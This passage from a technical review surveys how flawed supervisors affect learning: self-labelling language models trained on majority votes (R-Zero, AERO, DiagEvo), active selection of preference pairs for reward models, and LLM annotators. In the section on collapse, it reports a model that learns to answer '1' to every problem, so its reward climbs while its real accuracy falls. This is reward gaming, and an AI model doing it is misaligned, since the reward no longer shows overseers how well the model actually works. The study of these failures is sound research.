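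Co-teaching's two networks are less independent than two people, because they have the same design, train on the same labels, and differ mainly in their random starting parameters. Han and colleagues found that using two networks instead of one added 3 points of accuracy when half the labels were wrong and the errors were scattered across classes, and 14 points when 45% of each class's labels had been switched to one other class. The exchange can evidently correct some selection mistakes. But if most of a class's labels are wrong in the same way, both networks will learn the same wrong pattern.

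Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels*, try to get more varied predictions by combining two small language models of different designs, which memorize wrong labels at different speeds, with a large language model that relabels suspect texts. The large model learned mostly from other data, so it should make different mistakes from the supervisor's. However, it relabels only the texts that both small models fit confidently but whose losses still look too high. Texts that both small models fit with low loss go straight into the "clean" set, which could easily include the clerk's misfiled loans.

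The large model also receives similar texts from the clean set as examples, so it might copy the clerk's mistake from them. Asking it to label a random sample of the clean set without those examples could reveal where its labels differ from the clerk's.

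## Models that write their own problems and label the answers by vote

Some language models now train without outside labels. One copy of a model writes problems, another copy answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the label. The learner is then its own supervisor, and its votes determine both which problems it trains on and which answers count as correct.

### How R-Zero picks and labels its problems

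Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. Each round has three steps:

1. The Challenger trains to write problems that split the Solver's votes. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and $p$ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The Challenger's reward is $1 - 2\,|p - \tfrac12|$, minus a penalty if the wording resembles other problems in the same batch.
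2. The Challenger writes 8,000 new problems, and the Solver again answers each one ten times. The majority answer (strictly, the most common one) becomes the pseudo-label. A problem stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match it.
3. The Solver trains on these problems. It writes five new answers to each, which score 1 if they match the pseudo-label and 0 if they don't, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

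The reward is highest when exactly half the answers agree, which is a tie if the Solver gives only two different answers. Suppose that each problem has one right answer and one wrong answer that the Solver might give, and that the Solver gives the right one 70% of the time on four problems in five and 30% of the time on the fifth. The table shows how often the majority answer is correct for each split of the ten votes, with ties broken at random.

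| Split of votes | Challenger's reward | In the training set? | Chance that the label is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 1.0 | yes | 50% |
| 6–4 | 0.8 | yes | 71% |
| 7–3 | 0.6 | yes | 78% |
| 8–2 | 0.4 | no | 80% |
| 10–0 | 0 | no | 80% |

The Challenger therefore gets the highest reward for problems whose labels are correct no more than half the time. Requiring a larger majority would help only up to a point, because blind spots also produce large majorities, and even unanimous votes are wrong 20% of the time here.

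Split votes are useful because the Solver learns nothing from a problem when all five of its new answers match the label and so get the same score. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical work in which the amount left to learn from a problem is at least proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at one half. In that work $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, whereas R-Zero uses agreement with the majority. If there are two possible answers and the Solver is correct 30% of the time, agreement is 70%, and the measure of difficulty is the same because both give the same value of $p(1-p)$. But the majority label is then wrong, and training on it moves the Solver from 30% correct towards zero.

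With more than two answers, $p$ is also a poor guide to how close the vote was. If one answer gets five votes and five others get one each, $p$ and the reward are the same as in a five–five tie, even though the first vote has a clear winner.

### Gains, and then a decline

R-Zero improved all four models that Huang and colleagues used in their main tests. They also trained each Solver on problems from an untrained Challenger, which is the closest the paper comes to random selection. The table shows average scores on seven maths benchmarks.

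| Base model | Before training | Untrained Challenger | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Seeking out problems that split the vote therefore worked better than not seeking them, with the Solver supplying the labels in both cases. This is evidence against amplification on these benchmarks, at least over the three rounds of training the table covers. It isn't conclusive, because training the Challenger changes the problems' subject matter as well as how evenly they split the vote. The skills also carried over to general reasoning, where the 4B model's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2.

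Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the method for the 4B model. Without the repetition penalty, its maths average was 45.8 instead of 49.1. Without the three-to-seven filter, its maths average was 47.4 and its general average dropped to 26.7, close to its starting value. The filter discards both problems with near-unanimous votes and those with widely scattered votes, so this test can't show which exclusion matters. Huang and colleagues argue that scattered votes often point to an ambiguous or badly posed problem.

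The gains didn't last, as the next table shows for the 4B model over four rounds of 15 training steps each. The paper's figures for the model's peak range from 49.07 to 49.93. To measure label accuracy, the researchers compared the majority answers with a stronger model's, which they assumed were right. They used GPT-4o on 200 problems per round, and Gemini in a separate check.

| Training steps | Maths average | Labels correct according to GPT-4o | Labels correct according to Gemini |
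|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.58 | | |
| 15 | 48.06 | 79% | 71% |
| 30 | 48.44 | 69% | 56% |
| 45 | 49.07 | 63% | 49% |
| 60 | 46.52 | | 42% |

The model kept more than half of its gain after the drop at step 60, though Huang and colleagues call the drop a collapse. Smaller models peaked earlier, the 0.6-billion-parameter version at step 15 and the 1.7-billion-parameter version at about step 30.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The 0.6B model began to get worse when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4B model was still improving when only 49% were. They suggest that training only on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify the model's own biases. The comparison between models is not conclusive, since a small model might tolerate fewer wrong labels.

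Another of their experiments also suggests that wrong labels hurt performance. When a single model played both roles, only 63% of its labels were correct after the first round and 33% after the third, while its maths average fell from 47.3 to 45.6. Huang and colleagues think a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

### Harder problems or a worse labeller

Label accuracy can fall because the problems get harder or because the Solver gets worse at labelling. It can also seem to fall because the stronger model used to measure it makes more mistakes on harder problems. GPT-4o and Gemini gave estimates of label accuracy up to 14 points apart for the same training step.

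Harder problems explain much of the fall in R-Zero. The same step-15 Solver answered 59% of the first round's problems correctly but only 47% of the third round's, according to GPT-4o. The Solver doesn't seem to have got worse, since the step-45 version scored slightly higher on both sets (61% and 50.5%). But these scores are for single answers, and the majority answer can become less accurate even while single answers improve, if the remaining mistakes become more consistent.

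*Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the labeller. Its method, DiagEvo, tries to direct the Challenger towards the Solver's weaknesses. A separate language model compares a solution that reaches the majority answer with one that doesn't, finds where the reasoning diverges, and records the cause of the error in a memory. The Challenger then writes new problems about the most frequent causes. DiagEvo also keeps a problem only if the leading answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up.

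In each round, Wei and colleagues had three versions of the Solver label the same 200 problems, and people checked the reference answers. With a baseline similar to R-Zero, label accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth. On the same fifth-round problems, a Solver trained with the memory reached 72%, and one trained with both the memory and the vote-lead filter reached 75%. Since the problems were identical, that ten-point gap must come from the Solvers. (The last three points could easily be chance with only 200 problems.)

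This shows that R-Zero-style training produced a worse labeller than the alternative, but not that the labeller deteriorated. Testing for deterioration would require having the first-round Solver label the fifth-round problems. Benchmark scores suggest that any deterioration was small. When trained with the vote-lead filter but without the memory, the Solver's average score on maths benchmarks peaked at 69.5% in the third round and was still 69.0% in the fifth. So most of the 18-point fall in label accuracy probably came from the problems getting harder.

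Some of the added difficulty was of little use, because a reward for split votes is the same for a problem that requires better reasoning as for one that is merely confusing. Without the memory, the average problem grew from 46 words to 169, and Wei and colleagues give an example in which the Challenger had added a story but no new mathematical constraint. With the memory, problems also got harder but stayed at about 73 words.

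*AERO* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest fall in the accuracy of majority votes. In its system, one model writes problems, answers each one 16 times and criticizes its own answers. Judged against DeepSeek-R1's answers, the majority answer was right on 70% of problems in the first round, then 62%, 45%, 43% and 35% in later rounds.

AERO's selection rule may help explain why this fell so far. It scores the disagreement among 16 answers as their entropy divided by the maximum possible, 4 bits, and trains on problems that score between 0.3 and 0.7. An eight–eight tie has an entropy of 1 bit and scores 0.25, so the rule treats the problem as already mastered by the model. A problem needs at least three different answers to qualify, and a typical one might have three to six about equally common answers, so the most common answer can easily be wrong.

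AERO has the model solve the problem again instead of training on the majority answer. It takes the two most common answers and asks for one new solution assuming the first is wrong and another assuming the second is wrong. If the two new solutions agree, their answer becomes the label. Otherwise, AERO doesn't use the problem to train the Solver. These labels were 72% correct in the first round and 51% in the last. Their advantage over the majority answer may come partly from dropping the problems on which the two solutions disagreed.

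When Gao and colleagues trained on majority votes instead, the model's best overall score in five rounds was 46.9, compared with 45.7 before training and 48.5 for the full method. The model therefore improved somewhat even with poor labels, although picking the best of five rounds inflates both methods' scores.

### Why wrong votes can still teach

R-Zero's 4B Solver kept improving through step 45, when Gemini disagreed with about half of its labels. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026), which shares two authors with R-Zero, offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to parameters that all the problems share. In their measurements, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. One wrong label therefore does little harm, even to the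 model's output on its own problem. Wrong labels become harmful when many of them push the parameters in the same direction. A hundred equal pushes add up to a hundred times one push if they share a direction, but only about ten times if their directions are unrelated.

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of problems with a wrong majority in a batch of $B$. Let $R$ be how far their errors push the model off course, as a fraction of the update that correct labels would have produced. If the off-course part of each error is typically as large as a correct gradient, then

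$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g},$$

where $\rho_e$ is the average alignment between the errors on different problems and $\rho_g$ is the average alignment between the correct gradients. An alignment of 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction.

Suppose 30% of majorities are wrong and $\rho_g$ is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B on problems where the majority was right. If the errors are unrelated, $R$ is about 22% in a batch of 256 problems and 8% in a batch of 2,560. If the errors are as well aligned as the correct gradients, $R$ is about 35% in the smaller batch and never falls below 30% as the batch grows.

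To test this, Wilson and colleagues took a set of correctly scored answers and flipped some of the scores from right to wrong or the reverse. They flipped them either at random or by a shared rule, which marked the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. The table shows the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated and −1 opposite. (Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1.)

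| Share of scores flipped | At random | By the shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Random flips multiply the expected update by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the share of scores flipped. Random labelling errors shrink the differences between classifiers by the same factor. Systematic flips, which follow a rule, turned the update slightly away from the correct direction when they affected 30% of the scores. The model's real majority votes behaved like random flips. They gave the wrong score to 7.5% of the answers, and the resulting update had a cosine of 0.997 with the correct direction.

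This result may not carry over fully to R-Zero, because Wilson and colleagues used existing problems that nobody had selected for splitting the vote. A Challenger that finds one kind of confusing problem could fill a batch with it, and the Solver might then make the same mistake many times. R-Zero's repetition penalty discourages this, which may partly explain why removing it lowered the 4B model's score by more than three points. But the penalty compares only wording, so two problems that lead to the same mistake through different stories could both avoid it.

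Voted labels also do not fully replace correct ones. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 20 steps with each kind of label and tested it on 500 competition problems. Voted labels raised the accuracy of a single answer by 23.7 percentage points, nearly as much as the 26.2 points from correct labels. But they raised the accuracy of the majority vote over 64 answers by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 for correct labels. The model had mostly learned to give its majority answer more often. A self-labelling system uses that majority vote as its supervisor, so its single answers can become much more accurate with little improvement in the supervisor.

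### When every problem gets the same answer

Voting can also fail completely. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter maths model on existing problems, rewarding each of its 32 answers to a problem if it matched the majority. On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose about as fast as with correct labels. It peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. By step 1,200, the model answered every problem with a few incoherent words and the number 1.

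Answering 1 to every problem is the best possible strategy under the reward, because all 32 answers then match the majority and get full marks. The model's reward rose sharply just as its accuracy on the tests fell, so anyone who watched only the reward would have thought training was suddenly going very well. This concealment didn't require adaptive selection, since the model trained on a fixed set of problems.

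R-Zero's filter partly protects against this outcome, because a Solver that answered 1 every time would have unanimous votes and the filter would leave it nothing to train on. But the filter might not stop the decline from starting. A problem on which five of ten answers are 1 earns the Challenger its full reward before any repetition penalty, and if 1 becomes the pseudo-label, training makes that answer more common.

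Choosing easier problems prevented the collapse for as long as Shafayat and colleagues trained. They kept the third of DAPO on which the base model did best, measured either by how often its answers were correct or by how often they agreed with each other. With either measure, test accuracy held up through three passes over the subset, or about 1,090 steps, well past the point where the full set had caused a decline. Accuracy was also comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with correct labels. The same subset also prevented collapse in a 14-billion-parameter model.

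This is the opposite of R-Zero's preference for split votes. Training may have stayed stable partly because about 90% of answers soon matched the majority, which left only a weak training signal. Shafayat and colleagues note that the model could still collapse with longer training. They also didn't train on a random third of the problems for comparison, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of easy problems from the effect of a smaller training set. Repetition alone seems unlikely to explain the stability, since the model also collapsed when it trained on an easier set of 12,000 problems for more than two passes.

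*Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that label quality improved steadily during self-training. A model first trains on 2,000 easy problems with correct labels, then labels 18,000 harder ones itself. It accepts its answer if all its attempts agree, reconsiders the problem if they disagree slightly, and leaves the rest for a later round. Over three rounds, the average maths score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 32.6 to 40.3.

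This is consistent with the falling accuracy in R-Zero and AERO. Yu and colleagues start from correct labels, accept the clearest votes first and draw on a fixed set of problems, so no Challenger is generating problems that are harder for the Solver to label. But their rule would still accept a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Another possible safeguard is to take the votes from a frozen copy of the base model, so that the learner can't change its own labels. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training much more stable and gave comparable accuracy. In tests by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the frozen model were nearly as accurate as those from the current model but provided much less of the correct update. Their runs were also much shorter, so they are better evidence about early progress than about late collapse.

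### Disagreement between different solvers

R-Zero, DiagEvo and AERO all take their votes from a single model, so the votes can reveal only mistakes that the model makes some of the time. One of DiagEvo's problems is to find the sum of all real solutions to $\sqrt{x+6}=x$. Squaring both sides gives 3 and −2, but −2 doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the answer is 3. An early version of the Solver didn't check for this and answered 1.

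If the Solver forgot every time, its vote would be unanimous, and R-Zero would discard the problem as too easy. DiagEvo counts a weakness as mastered once average agreement on the problems that target it reaches 70%, so it could count a consistent mistake as mastery. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among answers doesn't establish that they are correct.

A second Solver, built from a different base model, might check the solutions and give 3 as its answer. Each Solver's votes would be unanimous, but the disagreement between the Solvers would show that at least one was wrong. As with two judges, the benefit depends on how often they are wrong on the same problems. If each Solver's majority answer is wrong on 20% of problems and their mistakes are independent, disagreements would expose at least 80% of the first Solver's wrong majority answers. If their mistakes have a correlation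 of 0.5, that minimum falls to 40%.

Disagreement between Solvers is more useful for choosing which problems need an answer from a more reliable source than for labeling them by a pooled vote. In the example, pooling the votes would produce a ten–ten tie between 1 and 3. A Challenger would receive the full reward for that tie under R-Zero's formula, and the pseudo-label would again be a random choice between two answers.

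## Choosing comparisons for reward models

A request for advice or a summary has many acceptable answers, unlike a maths problem, which has a correct answer, so that a second solver can expose a mistake. People also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. Developers of language models therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

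A comparison doesn't show why the rater chose one answer over the other. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, which was more up to date but also much longer, and the label would be the same whichever difference led to the choice.

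### Why near ties carry the most information

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, the chance that the rater picks A is

$$p = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

The predicted probability that one response is chosen over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring response has a 73% chance when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when the gap is 2. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed choices as likely as possible.

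The information in one comparison is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a tie, 0.105 for a gap of 2 and 0.018 for a gap of 4. One near tie therefore gives about as much information as 14 comparisons with a gap of 4, provided the two answers differ as much in their other features. Two almost identical answers also tie, but comparing them teaches the learner almost nothing. The best pairs are similar in quality but different in other ways, such as a terse answer and a thorough one.

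*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) turns this into a selection rule. Suppose the learner estimates the gap for one pair as 1.4 ± 1.0 and for another as 0.1 ± 0.2. The rule would query the second pair, because its gap could have either sign. The first gap is almost surely positive, so the better answer in that pair is already clear. Many earlier methods would query the first pair because its estimate is less certain. The rule's guarantee assumes that the rater's choices follow the true scores, with only random variation.

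Some near ties are still uninformative. If every plausible reward model predicts a 50% chance that the rater will prefer the first option, the rater's choice can't distinguish between the models. If one model predicts 90% and another 10%, the average is again 50%, but the choice is strong evidence for one of them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) scores each pair by subtracting the average entropy of the models' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction. The first pair scores zero and the second scores 0.53 bits.

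### When length decides a close call

Suppose a rater unknowingly adds 0.5 to the score of the longer answer.

| Shorter answer is better by | Chance it wins, unbiased rater | Chance it wins, biased rater |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 62% |
| 2 | 88% | 82% |

The rater tends to prefer the longer answer even when the shorter one is better, if the gap is less than 0.5. The most informative pairs are near ties, which are also the pairs that an irrelevant preference is most likely to decide. More labels won't correct this error. For the pair in the first row, the learner's estimate of the gap will settle at −0.4 instead of 0.1, and the learner will become confident that the longer answer is better.

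This alone doesn't make selection harmful. If the bonus is the same for every pair and the reward model can represent length, the labels fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly, with 0.5 added for length. The reward model then inherits the bonus whichever pairs the developer chooses. Choosing near ties only lets it learn the bonus from fewer labels.

Selection can matter if the rater uses length only to settle close calls. Suppose the rater adds 1 to the longer answer's score only when the true quality gap is below 0.5. There are six equally common kinds of pair, in which either the shorter or the longer answer is better by 0.2, 0.8 or 2. The reward model learns one weight for quality and one for length. The table shows the model's length bonus, in units of quality, after many labels.

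| How the developer chooses pairs | Learned length bonus | Pairs the model ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.4 | one kind in six |
| Near ties according to a fixed outside score | 1.0 | two kinds in six |
| Near ties according to the learner's current scores | 0.5 | one kind in six |

In the middle row, the learner sees only pairs with a true gap of 0.2. It learns the full bonus and applies it to every pair. This amplifies the rater's error, because the learner then misranks pairs in which the shorter answer is better by 0.8, which the rater usually ranks correctly. A learner that keeps updating its scores avoids this problem. Once its bonus passes 0.5, it scores those pairs as near ties and queries them, and the rater's choices bring the bonus back down.

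### Looking for large gaps instead

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested selection on about 60,000 prompts and found that pairs of answers with a large gap in quality worked much better than pairs of similar quality. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers. An ensemble of 20 small networks, built on an existing reward model, predicted each answer's score and the uncertainty in it. A selection rule then picked two answers, and a judge, the language model Qwen3-235B, rated each from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average rating was labelled the better one, and the networks were retrained after every 64 prompts.

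The researchers used the resulting pairs to train a reward model, which they tested on RewardBench 2. Separately, they used the pairs to train a language model by direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. They tested this model on four benchmarks. The table gives the improvement over the untrained model in percentage points.

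| Rule | Pair it chooses | Average gap in judge's scores | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | a strong answer and its toughest rival | 0.18 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | two answers that could each be the best | 0.27 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | the pair with the most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| UltraFeedback | the best of four random answers and one of the others | 0.94 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
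| Random | any two | 0.96 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | answers from a large and a small Qwen model | 1.63 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | the pair with the largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | one answer that could be the best and one that could be the worst | 2.78 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin | the judge's highest and lowest of all 30 | 3.32 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

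DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling are the paper's own rules. DeltaUCB chooses the pair with the largest difference between the top of one answer's uncertainty range and the bottom of the other's. MaxMin finds large gaps more directly, but the judge has to rate all 30 answers.

These results are compatible with the theory about near ties, which concerns how quickly a learner can estimate a rater's scores. A language model in direct training also needs rejected answers that are worth avoiding, and under the first two rules in the table, the judge rated the rejected answers almost as highly as the winners. When Melikidze and colleagues used only the 15 largest models to write answers, which removed most of the bad answers, the gain from double reversed Thompson sampling fell from 11.2 points to 1.7.

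Large gaps also protect individual labels from an irrelevant preference, as the 82% in the last row of the length table shows. But choosing pairs with large gaps can still pass that preference on to the learner. Suppose 30 answers have normally distributed quality with a standard deviation of 1, half of them are long, and the judge adds 0.5 to the scores of the long ones. If the developer pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, nearly every label is correct. Yet when the two differ in length, the long one wins about 90% of the time, compared with 64% for random pairs. A learner may ignore this pattern if it can recognize quality, but otherwise it may learn to write longer answers, even when the exposure ratio is close to zero.

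### What a sixth of the data buys

Melikidze and colleagues report that selection can give equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. In direct training, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by either of their rules beat 60,000 chosen at random. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset. The method also reduces only the number of labels needed, since it still requires 30 answers for every prompt.

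Some of the lead over random selection may come from tuning. The researchers chose the active rules' settings based on results on these benchmarks, while random selection had no such settings to tune. When they repeated their own two rules with five random seeds, the average gains in direct training were 11.4 and 10.1 points, still far above the 4.6 from random selection. But for reward models, the averages were 27.7 and 28.2 points, about the same as the 27.8 from the single random run. The lead also depends on the training method. With SimPO, an alternative to direct preference optimization, random selection gained 16.6 points and the two new rules gained 18.1 and 17.5.

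The same judge labeled the random and active pairs, so the experiment compares selection rules under one flawed supervisor. The judge agreed with human choices only 62.7% of the time on one set of comparisons, but the benchmark averages show no sign that the two new rules amplified its errors.

Those averages could still hide errors if the benchmarks favour the same answers as the judge. Three of the four benchmarks, which cover school maths, instruction following and common misconceptions, are scored using fixed answers or rules. The fourth, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to compare answers, and the paper doesn't name the model. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for more than half of double reversed Thompson sampling's lead over random selection. Without that benchmark, the gain is 8.3 points, against 3.6 for random selection, so the rule still helps, but less.

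DeltaQwen doesn't use the judge. It treats the larger Qwen model's answer as the better one, and it had the largest gain on AlpacaEval 2, 31.6 points, so a model can score high on that benchmark without learning the judge's mistakes. High scores could still reflect a style that large models share and that model judges rate highly. A better test would be to ask people to compare answers from models trained on randomly selected and actively selected data.

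### Simulated raters and human ones

Zhou and Biyik compared random and active selection using both simulated and human preferences. Their reward models score short stretches of movement in simulated control tasks, such as walking or twirling a pen. Their method tracks uncertainty along 200 directions in which the network's weights can vary, rather than for every weight, and updates it after each comparison. They ran this method and four others on 12 tasks. Each method started with eight comparisons and chose 60 more from a pool of 150,000.

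The simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula and made mistakes on roughly 5–15% of pairs, most often on near ties. Active selection clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods when it chose pairs on which plausible models disagreed. For Zhou and Biyik's own method, the difference was too small to be reliable. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions, regardless of whether the plausible models disagreed, worked less well overall.

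With preferences from crowd workers, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random selection, and none predicted the preferences well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers wanted different things. If half prefer fast walking and half prefer smooth walking, a single set of scores fits neither group. Pairs that look like near ties may then be disagreements between people, which more labels won't resolve.

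The human result is a reason not to count on savings from active selection, but it isn't evidence of amplification. Active selection showed no advantage, but it didn't do worse either. The measure was how well the reward model predicted preferences, which a model could improve on by copying the workers' biases. Better predictions also made little difference to behaviour in the simulated tasks, where the policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well.

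### Mixing self-labelled and queried pairs

Asking for fewer comparisons leaves most of the pool unlabelled. A model can label the rest itself, but Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) warn in *COACT* that a model training on its own judgments may reinforce its mistakes. Their method, CoAct, lets the model label pairs on which its answers mostly agree and sends some of the others to a more reliable source.

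In each round of CoAct, the model answers every problem eight times. The most common answer becomes the preferred one and the least common becomes the rejected one. CoAct then sends 300 of these pairs to be checked. Some are the pairs with the least agreement among the eight answers. The others have high agreement, but the model's internal representations of their problems are unlike those of any problem the checker has already confirmed it got right. High-agreement pairs that aren't sent for checking keep the model's own labels. CoAct also has the model write new problems similar to the confirmed ones.

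The search for confident mistakes works surprisingly well. In the fourth round, 83–87% of the high-agreement pairs it flagged had the wrong preference, compared with 70–74% when picking the pairs with the least agreement from the same group. This is an advantage over methods that query only when votes are split, but it depends on mistakes occurring on unfamiliar problems. The model that forgot to check its solutions to $\sqrt{x+6}=x$ could easily make that mistake on an equation resembling many it had solved correctly.

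Xu and colleagues call the checker an oracle and describe its role as human annotation, but in the main experiments it was GPT-5 with access to the reference answers. The table shows accuracy after four rounds. The near-tie rule sends the checker the pairs whose preferences the model is least certain about. With both this rule and random selection, training uses only checked pairs.

| Model and problems | Random | Near ties | CoAct |
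|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school maths | 34.6% | 37.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama3-8B, competition maths | 12.1% | 11.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 9.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, competition maths | 70.9% | 70.5% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, physics | 44.1% | 51.3% | 54.0% |

With such a reliable supervisor, choosing near ties helped most in physics and made little difference in competition maths. CoAct did best throughout, but much of its lead came from extra training data. When Llama3-8B trained only on the pairs that CoAct sent for checking, it reached 36.4% on school maths, less than two points above random selection. Adding self-labelled pairs raised this to 41.2%, and then adding new problems raised it to 43.6%.

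CoAct initially did worse than random selection with checked labels, when the self-labels were poor. Llama3-8B started at 4.6% accuracy on competition maths. After one round, it had reached 8.5% with CoAct and 11.4% with random selection. CoAct didn't overtake random selection until the third round.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on how much self-labelled pairs can help. With $N_o$ checked pairs and $N_s$ self-labelled ones, of which a share $\varepsilon$ are wrong, the mixture should reduce the model's shortfall from the best possible policy by a factor of at least

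$$\sqrt{1+\frac{N_s(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{N_o}}.$$

For 300 checked pairs and 3,000 self-labelled ones with 30% errors, the factor is 1.6. But the theorem assumes random errors, which can weaken the signal but not reverse it. Suppose the model makes the same mistake on 100 similar problems and the checker corrects ten. If CoAct keeps the other 90, the training data for these problems contain 90 wrong preferences and ten right ones, so the self-labelled pairs outweigh the corrections.

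### Which studies hold the rater fixed

These studies differ in how well they could detect amplification.

| Study | Rater | Random selection with the same rater? | Source of the final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, biases unknown | yes | mostly fixed answers, partly another model's judgment |
| Zhou and Biyik, simulated | errors mainly on near ties | yes | simulated preferences |
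| Zhou and Biyik, human | crowd workers, biases unknown | yes | preferences |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 with reference answers | yes, but without self-labelled pairs | correct answers |

None of these studies uses a rater with a known systematic bias, so none can show how selection changes the effect of such a bias. A simulation could test this with few resources. Researchers could add a fixed bonus for an irrelevant feature to the rater's scores, train reward models with both kinds of selection, and count how often each model misranks pairs, judged by the scores without the bonus. They would also need runs with an unbiased rater, like the runs with correct labels in Uy's experiment.

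The closest comparison for CoAct would keep the self-labelled pairs and new problems but choose the 300 checked pairs at random. That would show whether checking the suspicious pairs prevents self-reinforcement better than checking random ones.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can also replace human annotators in ordinary active learning, where the annotator assigns categories instead of comparing answers. This makes labels cheap, but if one model does all the labeling, its mistakes affect every round. A natural safeguard is to combine several models. *Next Generation Active Learning* (Qi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of seven to nine billion parameters. The table shows how often their labels were correct.

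| Texts | Range of the five models | Majority vote | Trained combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 77.6–83.5% | 82.5% | 88.9% |
| Film reviews | 88.4–95.0% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| Questions | 48.7–76.8% | 73.2% | 80.4% |
| Medical abstracts | 62.2–73.1% | 68.0% | 77.7% |

The vote beat the average model on every dataset but never beat the best one, as expected if the weaker models often share mistakes. The trained combination did better than both the vote and the best model. It learns which models to trust on which categories from each model's probabilities and the consistency of that model's repeated answers. It trained on 50 correct labels and then on its own confident pseudo-labels for other texts.

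Qi and colleagues report that active learning with the combined annotator performed about as well as with human labels. They also tested random selection, but their main aim was to compare annotators, so the study doesn't establish whether active selection amplifies the annotators' errors. The label accuracies above also come from randomly chosen texts. If the exposure ratio were 1.2, as with the crowd workers of Totakura and colleagues, the combined annotator's error rate on medical abstracts would rise from 22% to 27% among the selected texts.

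To limit the damage from wrong labels, the method halves the weight of any label that disagrees with the learner's earlier prediction. Like Rehbein and Ruppenhofer's filter, this should work better on isolated mistakes than on consistent ones.

The 50 correct labels allow the combination to overrule a mistaken majority, because they show when a model in the minority tends to be right. For rare kinds of text that the labels don't cover, the combination has to rely on the models' own confidence.

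## Checks that bring in information the supervisor lacks

Only some remedies for a flawed supervisor add new information, as the fifty correct labels did for the combined annotator of Qi and colleagues. More answers from the same supervisor can correct random error and help with hard cases, but correcting a blind spot requires a source with information the supervisor lacks and a check that sends that source the right examples.

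### Asking the same supervisor again

The simplest remedy is relabelling, which means collecting several labels for the same example and keeping the most common one. For two classes, *STARS* (Yu, Shi and Yu, 2023) proves that this lowers the error rate if the labels are independent and each is wrong less than half the time. The table shows how often the majority is wrong at two individual error rates.

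| Labels per example | Each label wrong 30% of the time | Each label wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 70% |
| 3 | 22% | 78% |
| 5 | 16% | 84% |
| 11 | 8% | 92% |
| 21 | 3% | 97% |

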